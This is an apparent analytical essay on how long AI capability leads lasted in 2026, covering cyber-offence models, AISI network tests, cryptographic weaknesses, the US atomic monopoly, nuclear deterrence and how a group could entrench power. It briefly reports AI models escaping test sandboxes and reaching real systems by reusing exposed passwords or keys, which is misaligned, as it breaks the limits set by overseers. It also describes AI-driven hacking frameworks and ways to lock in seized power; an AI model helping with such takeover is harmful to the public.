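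On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for serving defenders first, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A few defenders can protect many people because the same software is so widely used. Anthropic estimates that, for most of its partners, a major attack on the partner's code could affect more than 100 million people. But it also thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. By June it had chosen about 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of those.

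Finding flaws was also much faster than fixing them. More than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched at launch, according to the blog post *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos*. In June Anthropic called verifying, disclosing and patching flaws the new bottleneck. Its figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws found, so we can't tell from it how many the partners had patched.

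Until those patches were out, Anthropic held a large stock of zero-days in some of the world's most widely used software, which would be valuable to a company planning an attack. It says it reported the flaws to the people who could fix them. For many of those still unpatched, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that can later prove what the company knew without revealing the details now. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic used any of these flaws in an attack.

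### The sceptical reading of Mythos

Readers have good reason to discount some of this. Almost all the evidence in April came from Anthropic, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is also a good way to advertise it. Outsiders couldn't examine flaws Anthropic hadn't disclosed, and a hash doesn't prove that a flaw is serious.

The published examples are also a little less alarming than they sound. Crashing an OpenBSD machine doesn't give an attacker control of it, and the Linux attack only works if the attacker already has a user account. In AISLE's experiment, small models found many known flaws once someone told them which files to read, so Mythos Preview's advantage may have been partly in finding the right files. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on The Last Ones, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes that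 network as small and "weakly defended".

These objections cast doubt on what Mythos Preview could have done to a well-defended target, but the model still had a lead. Maintainers took the example flaws seriously enough to patch them. No earlier model had completed AISI's attack, and Epoch AI, which has no stake in Anthropic's sales, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend.

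### How soon others caught up

OpenAI closed part of Anthropic's lead within weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. GPT-5.5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview at CAISI's security puzzles but much worse at writing exploits. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

It is harder to say when OpenAI matched the rest. On 1 September it said that its new model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Astra later took over a much harder network than the one Mythos Preview had been the first to beat. OpenAI had therefore probably caught up within five months.

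Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the same kind of hacking ability at about the same time, and its weights were public. This was only about three months after Anthropic's forecast. Z.ai is one company rather than "many", but a single developer can give the capability to anyone with the hardware by publishing its model's weights.

Anthropic had also given up part of its exclusive access on 9 June, when it released the related model Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. A week earlier, it had said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level capabilities. Customers then had a powerful model, but Anthropic's staff and the people they approved still had the fullest access to its hacking capabilities.

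### Record patching, then more attacks

In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovered old flaws, The Record reports. On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter called this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

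Defenders used the summer to patch software. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

AI-assisted attacks increased soon afterwards. On 24 November the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described those seen since September, and *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) sets out its findings. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run a series of hacking tools by itself. Security testers had built these frameworks to check their clients' defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex,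 was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The FBI said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

The agents worked fast, searched exhaustively, learned from their failures and cost little to run. But the NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents were also easy to detect, though future ones might be stealthier.

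Defenders and attackers were therefore mostly dealing with different weaknesses. Glasswing's partners were looking for unknown flaws in widely used software. The NCSC said attackers could now find weaknesses such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface in minutes. A software maker can't patch a customer's forgotten key, so even a much longer head start for Glasswing's partners would have stopped few of these attacks.

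The patching may have left attackers with only the old weaknesses. They may also have needed nothing better, since the old weaknesses were everywhere. The NCSC's account fits both explanations. The NCSC also doesn't name the open models involved, so the arrival of GLM-5.3 just before the rise at most suggests a link.

David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defensive systems aren't mature enough to rely on. A hospital can't accept mistakes from an agent reconfiguring its network the way a criminal can accept an agent's failed attacks. This is another reason to expect the defenders' delay *D* to be long.

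By the autumn, criminals and several governments could all hack cheaply with AI. They could do a lot of damage this way, but it gave none of them much advantage over the others.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the hardest test network

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, to a small group of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's results. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 with the same tools. These figures come only from OpenAI's tests. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. Mozilla began making repairs soon after it received the reports.

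Within five days, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which it said was better at finding flaws and less likely to escape from its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). It isn't possible to tell from the two announcements alone which company was ahead.

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps took five months to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

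| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

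The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. All the runs were on one network with no active defenders, who might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results don't describe the models as released to the public.

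Even so, the result matters for comparing exploitation time with the length of the lead. Once the model is ready, the action *A* for a single break-in takes hours and costs roughly $168 in model usage at the median price. Attacks on a thousand similar networks would cost roughly $168,000, and a lead of a few weeks is more than long enough to carry them out.

The step from Sol to Astra was also very abrupt, from never solving the network to solving it every time. An organisation that had tested its defences against Sol would have felt safe, but it would no longer have been safe once someone used Astra against it.

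OpenAI had this full capability before it released the model to the public. AISI tested an early copy of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model with safeguards about a week later. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had a lead over Anthropic, or how long any lead lasted, because AISI hasn't yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

### Two companies with the same kind of secret

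In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One was HAWK, a proposed method of signing messages to prove who sent them, and the other was a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

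The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was an excellent time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world was already replacing older methods with "post-quantum" ones, designed to withstand quantum computers, and AI could test the replacements before everyone depended on them. He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that encryption relies on at the same time.

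The companies handled their next discoveries very differently. On 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods.

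Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, and the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

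Both discoveries came "in recent months", so whichever company was first had at most a few months before the other found weaknesses too. It isn't public whether they found the same ones. The close timing is not very surprising, since the two companies were running similar tests with similar models. But it means that other developers could follow soon, and the statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". A lab that found such a weakness and kept quiet would leave no public sign of it.

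Others besides the two companies and one government knew about the discovery. The NCSC confirmed that it was "new" and "valid" and said it had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had also been briefed, in a post collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods, was at risk. Still, for a time only a few people knew about a threat to the internet security that almost everyone else depended on.

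A secret like this can be worth more than a zero-day. In the worst case, its holder could read private messages or forge the signatures that computers use to verify software updates. The companies' assurance suggests that these particular weaknesses are hard to exploit, but outsiders can't check whether that's true.

A weak algorithm also takes much longer to remove than an ordinary software flaw. A software maker can fix an ordinary flaw with one patch, but a weak algorithm has to be replaced in every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI know the details and are hurrying a change they had planned to finish several years from now, but they still expect it to take until the first half of 2027. Most other organisations will probably be slower. So the defenders' delay *D* could be far longer than any lead over a rival company. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted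 data to read later. Changing the algorithm doesn't protect what they have already copied, so for those messages the delay never ends.

Defenders won't know to hurry unless the discovery is announced, but an announcement also alerts rival laboratories that there is something to find. Withholding the names of the algorithms makes the announcement less useful to rivals, but it means defenders have to replace everything that might be affected.

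Having two discoverers offers some protection against abuse. If one company had started reading other people's messages, the other would have understood how it was possible and might have exposed it. That protection is weaker against abuse by the government, which both companies informed. The NSA's public call to migrate suggests that it wants American systems repaired, but it might still use the same knowledge against foreign ones in the meantime.

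### How long the leads lasted

| What the leader had | Who caught up | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, announced 7 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on some tests | Less than a month |
| Mythos Preview | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Probably five months at most |
| Mythos Preview | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with public weights | About five months |
| GPT-6 Cyber, released 5 November | Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, if it was comparable | Five days |
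| Weaknesses in cryptography | The other American company | A few months at most |

These leads were short, as the optimists would expect, but they were long enough for their holders to find thousands of flaws and probe the foundations of internet security. What happened in 2026 is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can do anything important within a few months.

The leading companies say they used the time mainly for defence, and much of the visible evidence supports this, such as the patches, the wider access for defenders and the early reports to governments. But nobody outside the companies has published a check of how their staff used the strongest models. Anthropic was also discussing the "offensive and defensive" abilities of Mythos Preview with American officials, and it isn't publicly known whether any government used it to attack. The companies also did not always keep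 control of their models. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

### Breaking in and governing

Nobody is known to have used any of these leads to gain political control. That is weak evidence about whether someone could have, because nobody is known to have tried. The leads belonged mostly to two companies that were preparing to sell shares to the public and had strong commercial reasons to look trustworthy. An attempt could also be under way undetected, with someone still collecting software flaws or planting backdoors in government networks.

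There are better reasons to doubt that a lead in hacking is enough. A government's power depends on officials, police and soldiers who carry out its decisions. Someone who breaks into a ministry can read its messages, delete its files or shut it down, but this doesn't make the staff obey. Whoever compromised the European Commission in October did not gain its power to propose laws. An intruder who wants to rule also needs the networks afterwards, and the most destructive attacks would damage them.

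Legal authority can also outweigh technical ability. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to it and to Mythos 5. By September Anthropic had released a newer Fable model, so the interruption to its business was temporary. But the government had used a legal order to intervene against a company with one of the world's best hacking models, and it didn't need a better model of its own to do so.

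The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. That is reasonable for thieves and spies, who make up most of the attackers the agency deals with. It is less informative about a rare insider who would use hacking as one part of a plan to take over a state, for example to cut off the government's communications during a coup. Such a plotter would still need soldiers, or a robot army they could hack.

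## Why a lead over rival states may not be usable

A state that wants to use an AI lead against a rival state has to defeat it or frighten it into giving way. It can't expect the rival's army to cooperate, whereas people plotting a coup hope that their own country's soldiers and officials will. The United States had a lead that seemed ideal for this when it tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, more than four years before the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. During that time, the Soviet Union still took a hard line in negotiations over Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

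### Four years with the only atomic bombs

For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of historian David Holloway's book of the same name, puts the number at nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. These were far too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union. Stalin's government knew this from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied on the American project.

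Delivering the bombs would have been slow. In early 1948, 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb, and when the crisis over Berlin began that March, the only assembly team was in the Pacific preparing for tests. The air force had six trained atomic crews and enough modified bombers for a single group. It sent Charles Lindbergh to inspect the crews, and he reported that their average pilot was less skilled than the average airline pilot. An attack would have taken weeks and used a few dozen bombs. The general in charge of the bombers thought a successful attack would need at least 200, all delivered at once.

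Even a larger attack might not have won a war. In May 1949 a military committee assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. Its *Harmon Report* (1949) estimated up to 2.7 million deaths and 4 million other casualties, but the committee didn't expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet Union surrender. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that American planners assumed Soviet armies would drive the Allies out of Western Europe, and that the Allies would have to fight their way back as they had in 1944. Even without a bomb, the Soviet Union could threaten the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

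The United States also never worked out what to demand. Its main proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put the world's atomic resources, including American ones, under an international authority. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, rejected the plan as a way to secure "a veiled monopoly" for the United States, according to American Scientist. Holloway writes that President Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. Truman's most overt diplomatic use of the bomb was sending B-29 bombers to Europe during the Berlin crisis, and those aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs.

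Stalin expected threats and decided to meet them with what he called "tenacity and steadfastness". Holloway thinks the American atomic bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, since a concession might look like weakness and invite more pressure.

Preparation was too slow to meet the condition *P* + *A* < *L*. Three years into a four-year lead, the United States had about a quarter of the bombs its bomber commander wanted. But the delay was partly a choice, because the country had demobilised, cut its air force's budget, and kept the size of the stockpile so secret that even the secretary of the navy didn't know it. A government seeking domination would have built more bombs sooner, so the monopoly is only weak evidence that four years could never have been enough.

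Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly more aggressively. *Nuclear monopoly* (Quester, 2000) sets out the case that a preventive war with the primitive bombs of the 1940s might have avoided a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. According to Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the advocates Quester discusses include Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and he would have carried out the threat.

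Quester argued that the United States held back because a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also doubted that a preventive war would have solved the problem permanently. The moral explanation wouldn't apply to many dictatorships, or to a small group that had already seized power at home.

American leaders also had to guess how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that decisions about diplomacy, deployments and demobilisation all depended on this. The first Soviet test came several years earlier than the CIA thought probable. According to estimates in Carnegie Quarterly, the Soviet Union would probably have needed until 1951 or 1952 to test a bomb without stolen secrets. A government that overestimates its lead may still be preparing to use it when it ends.

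The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union showed three years later that it could build one too. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, concludes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every such American advance, and that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

### Why a first strike has to be almost perfect

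Today's main AI rivals both have nuclear weapons, so the one that is behind is much better protected than the Soviet Union was in 1945. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that a country with a secure second strike can resist a rival with much better AI on anything it cares about enough.

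A much richer state cannot easily coerce a nuclear-armed rival. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet have little ability to coerce it. The 100-fold income gap in Sytsma's economic model might therefore not give the leader control over a nuclear-armed follower.

To prevent a rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons, an attacker would have to destroy them all at once, stop the rival from ordering a launch, or shoot down the missiles that survived. Weapons on submarines are the hardest to find. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. AI might detect faint traces of submarines by combining sonar, magnetic and satellite data, but the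 defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy.

China and Russia also keep missiles on trucks. AI should be good at spotting these in satellite images, but the countermeasures are cheap. A country can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster, all without AI as good as the attacker's.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union had a system designed to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

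The task is demanding. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers (invented numbers), and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all ten submarines | Chance of destroying all 110 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In a real strike, failures wouldn't be independent. A breakthrough that exposes one submarine might expose them all, which would improve the attacker's odds, but one decoy could also fool every sensor at once. The attacker can't know in advance which will happen, because it can't rehearse the strike on the real target. Even testing malware on a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of all of China's nuclear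 weapons with certainty, and would risk the country on it.

Strategists disagree about whether a strike on a rival's nuclear weapons must destroy all of them to be useful. Many academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long put more value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could make American threats more credible well before it made a perfect strike possible. Better AI can't settle how many cities a leader would risk, because that is a political question.

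### What very fast progress would have to achieve

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion. That depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than the other side adapts. A partial precedent is the US effort to track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times good at tracking them, but never good enough to destroy them all.

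The most worrying advance may be one that a rival cannot see, such as a sudden improvement in how well an army analyses the data it already collects. Such an improvement gives the rival no warning, unlike covering the ocean with sensors, which gives it years. The rival might therefore not know that it needed to move its launchers more often. Even then, Winter-Levy expects the attacker's own testing and planning to take much longer than the technical breakthrough.

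A fuller reply comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, who thinks a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. The attacker would have to do six things:

- prevent the rival from launching its missiles as soon as it detects the attack
- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy the underground silos
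- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost of attack compared with defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, the advantage shifts to the defender. Cheaper engineering could also make it affordable to build radar satellites that look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow them, and missiles accurate enough to use much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike with such warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the taboo against using them.

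The savings may be too small for this argument to hold. Pimpale expects AI to cut military costs about tenfold, citing the accounts of two rocket companies that put 28% to 48% of their spending into research and development and 21% to 22% into administration. Even if AI eliminated both expenses, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to eliminate roughly 70% to 80% of the remaining costs, which include materials and physical work such as welding. Pimpale replies that much of the price of parts pays for engineering. For example, an instrument that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost a few thousand.

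Pimpale expects these cost reductions by the mid-2030s. Building tens of thousands of interceptors and launching them into orbit would take years, and a rival could watch it happen. A lead of three to seven months is much too short for this, unless faster AI research turns it into a lead of years or AI finds a way to disarm a rival without much new hardware.

### From a capable model to a working weapon

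An army gains nothing from an AI model it cannot yet use. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the contest between the United States and China as a marathon of adoption, not the sprint to a single invention that it is commonly thought to be. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, similarly argues that because ideas in AI spread within months, the military advantage goes to whoever gets them into service fastest. Nuclear weapons were different because their materials stayed scarce even after the physics became textbook knowledge.

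For a lead that depends on military use, the relevant length is

lead in service = capability lead + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that American laboratories are five months ahead of Chinese ones, the American military takes 18 months to put a new capability into service, and the Chinese military takes 12. China would then field the capability a month before the United States.

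In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy meant to speed up its adoption of AI. The Pentagon aims to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* describes this as a serious attempt to fix the military's usual failure, which is slow adoption rather than a shortage of inventions. The plan could still fail if offices refuse to share data or accept one another's security approvals. China has tried to remove similar obstacles by drawing universities and commercial companies into military work.

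Thirty days may be enough to put a chatbot on an office network, but putting AI on a ship or missile is much harder. Dotterrer points out that military AI often has to run where connections to a data centre fail, on weaker hardware than the model was built for. Adapting it takes people who understand both software and combat. The US Army trains such officers but has promoted them less often than their peers, so it risks losing them to private companies.

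AI could shorten some of the work itself:

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Contracts, security paperwork and compliance documents | Decisions about budgets and suppliers |
| Testing | Simulated trials and analysis of the results | Live trials |
| Integration | Writing code and adapting models to weaker hardware | Fitting equipment to ships, aircraft and bases |
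| Production | Design and engineering | Getting materials, building factories and making the weapons |
| Training | Practice in simulators | Exercises with real units and changes to military doctrine |

Good robots could shorten some of the physical work too, but they would have to be built first. Hacking and intelligence analysis avoid most of these delays because they need little new equipment, which makes them the military uses best suited to a short lead. They may still not be enough to coerce a nuclear power. States have tried to do so through cyber operations, propaganda or sanctions, with a record Winter-Levy calls "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

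### What a rival can do while it is behind

A state that is behind can act while the leader prepares. Before it had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union stole American designs for them and refused to negotiate under pressure. A state that is behind in AI could also attack the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*. Any state that bid aggressively for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

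AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises the argument that a state that built superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of the system, and endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore threaten or carry out cyberattacks, and the threat alone might be enough to deter that state. Pimpale adds other options, including poisoning training data and disrupting supply chains, but warns that physical attacks on data centres would probably start a war.

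If a rival takes a time *S* to discover a plan and disrupt it, the leader's condition becomes

*P* + *A* < the smaller of *L* + *D* and *S*.

A state can therefore be far ahead and still run out of time. But *S* could easily be the longer of the two. The rival has to learn what a secret project can do, decide that the danger is real and get into well-guarded systems, perhaps all within a few months. Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage is useful only before an attack. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only early on, because later the leader would already have trained its most capable systems. Sabotage might also gain the rival only a few months.

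In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics. They think states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the task is to make those threats more stable. Lonergan (2025) is more sceptical. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* treats the original proposal as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence.

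The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the argument from nuclear deterrence. If China is sure that its submarines would survive any attack, it has less to fear from American superintelligence and less reason to risk a war by sabotaging it. Sabotage makes most sense to a government that thinks AI will soon make its nuclear weapons useless. Such a government could attack or put its missiles on hair-trigger alert even if no AI system could ever disarm it.

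### Amodei's plan to use the lead

Dario Amodei wants democracies to seek the kind of advantage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would find it harder to hold out, and the temporary lead could become durable.

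China could answer this offer as Molotov answered the Baruch Plan, by calling it a monopoly with an international name. It could also refuse to be intimidated, as Stalin did, and it has the nuclear weapons to back up a refusal that Stalin lacked in 1946. Military superiority might deter China from attacking its neighbours without persuading it to accept the coalition's terms.

The coalition would also need export controls to make its lead last, because recruiting countries and sharing benefits would take years. Dotterrer considers these controls porous and vulnerable to political change. In December 2025, the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, although most of the world's largest AI computing clusters still relied on chips of that generation. Racing to build AI also leaves less time to make sure that anyone can control it.

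The atomic monopoly gives Amodei's plan some support, though. Holloway writes that the bomb gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which it did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The United States never managed to force the Soviet Union to give way, but it used those years to build an alliance. The monopoly ended less than five months after the treaty, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, but NATO survived and still exists.

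## How power taken in a short window could outlast the lead

NATO outlasted the US atomic monopoly because its members wanted to keep the alliance. A group that has taken over its own government can't count on that kind of support, so it has to make itself hard to remove before its opponents get equally good AI.

Even if the opposition gets an equally capable model, that alone wouldn't restore the old balance of power. Suppose a ruler controls 90% of a country's AI chips and the opposition can use the other 10%. With the same model, the ruler can run nine times as many copies as the opposition, and also commands the police.

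Domestic opponents are in a much weaker position than foreign rivals because they live under the ruler's laws and depend on the country's data centres, banks and courts, while foreign governments have their own. Nuclear weapons may be enough to keep foreign governments out, as they help North Korea's government resist far richer enemies. But dominating other countries requires staying ahead of them. Foreign rivals who catch up could therefore end a ruler's bid for world domination without ending the dictatorship at home.

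### How a temporary weakness becomes permanent

Dictators faced a version of this problem long before AI. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, asks when a dictator can remove rival officers without provoking them into a coup. Let *p₁* be the chance that a coup would succeed now, and *p₂* the chance that it would succeed later if the dictator left the officers alone. A purge of size *c* cuts the later chance to *p₂*/(1 + *c*). The officers have no reason to strike immediately as long as

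*p₂*/(1 + *c*) ≥ *p₁*.

If a coup has a 10% chance of succeeding now and would have a 30% chance later, the dictator can purge officers until the later chance is also 10%. The purge makes the officers' temporary weakness permanent, but they put up with it because striking now would give them no better odds.

An AI lead could create the same kind of weakness. If a ruler's AI can find plotters and the officers have no way to hide from it, *p₁* stays low while the lead lasts. By the time the army has equally good AI, the officers who might have used it against the ruler may be gone.

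Sudduth's data on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003 fit the model. For about three years, dictators who came to power in a coup were less likely than other dictators to be overthrown in one, because their success had shown that enough armed men were on their side. For about six years, they were also more likely to purge officers. Within months of his 1969 coup in Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry dismissed three of the officers who had put him in power, and a later revolt by one of them failed. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, tried to dismiss an army chief who still had the army's support, and the army overthrew Sharif within 17 hours.

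Many of these rulers stayed in power for years. In a thesis on coups and *autocoups*, in which a sitting leader breaks the rules to stay in office, Zhu finds that leaders installed by coups lasted 6.6 years on average and autocoup leaders another 9.4 years. At least 61 of the 154 coup-installed leaders were still in power after five years, as were at least 41 of the 60 autocoup leaders. These figures exclude leaders who lasted less than 180 days, and the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant once Zhu accounts for regime type.

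Even without AI, rulers who survived their first six months have often stayed in power many times longer than an AI lead of four to seven months, though lasting for decades is much harder.

### Ways to make power hard to remove

The times in this table are rough estimates, except for the constitutional changes, which come from Hungary.

| Mechanism | Time to put in place | What it requires | What could reverse it |
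|---|---|---|---|
| New constitutional and electoral rules | One to two years | Office and a large enough majority | An equally large majority for the opposition |
| Obedient AI in place of officials and soldiers | Years, though less for office work | Office and capable AI, but no lead | Sabotage, or a revolt by those who maintain the systems |
| Surveillance | Months where the state already has the data | Office; a lead makes it harder to evade | Better concealment, or officials who refuse to act on it |
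| Buying up computing power | Years | Money, which a lead may bring in | New chips that others buy |
| Rationing computing power | Weeks to months | Office | Repeal, or access to foreign data centres |
| Licences that exclude rivals | Months to years | Office, or influence over those who hold it | Repeal, courts or foreign competitors |
| A ban on open models | Months to pass, years to take full effect | Office | Repeal, or foreign releases |

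None of these strictly requires a lead over rival AI companies. A short lead mainly helps someone get into office or gain influence over officeholders.

**Constitutional and electoral rules.** Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution on its own. A scholar of Hungarian constitutional law wrote in Mandiner's *Hungary is on the Verge of Tyranny* (2013) that the party amended the constitution twelve times in its first year. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012) describes how Fidesz remade the constitutional order in two years and gave loyalists long-term posts from which they could veto later governments' decisions. Fidesz needed no technological advantage to do this. AI could have sped up the drafting and found legal loopholes, but the party would still have needed the votes.

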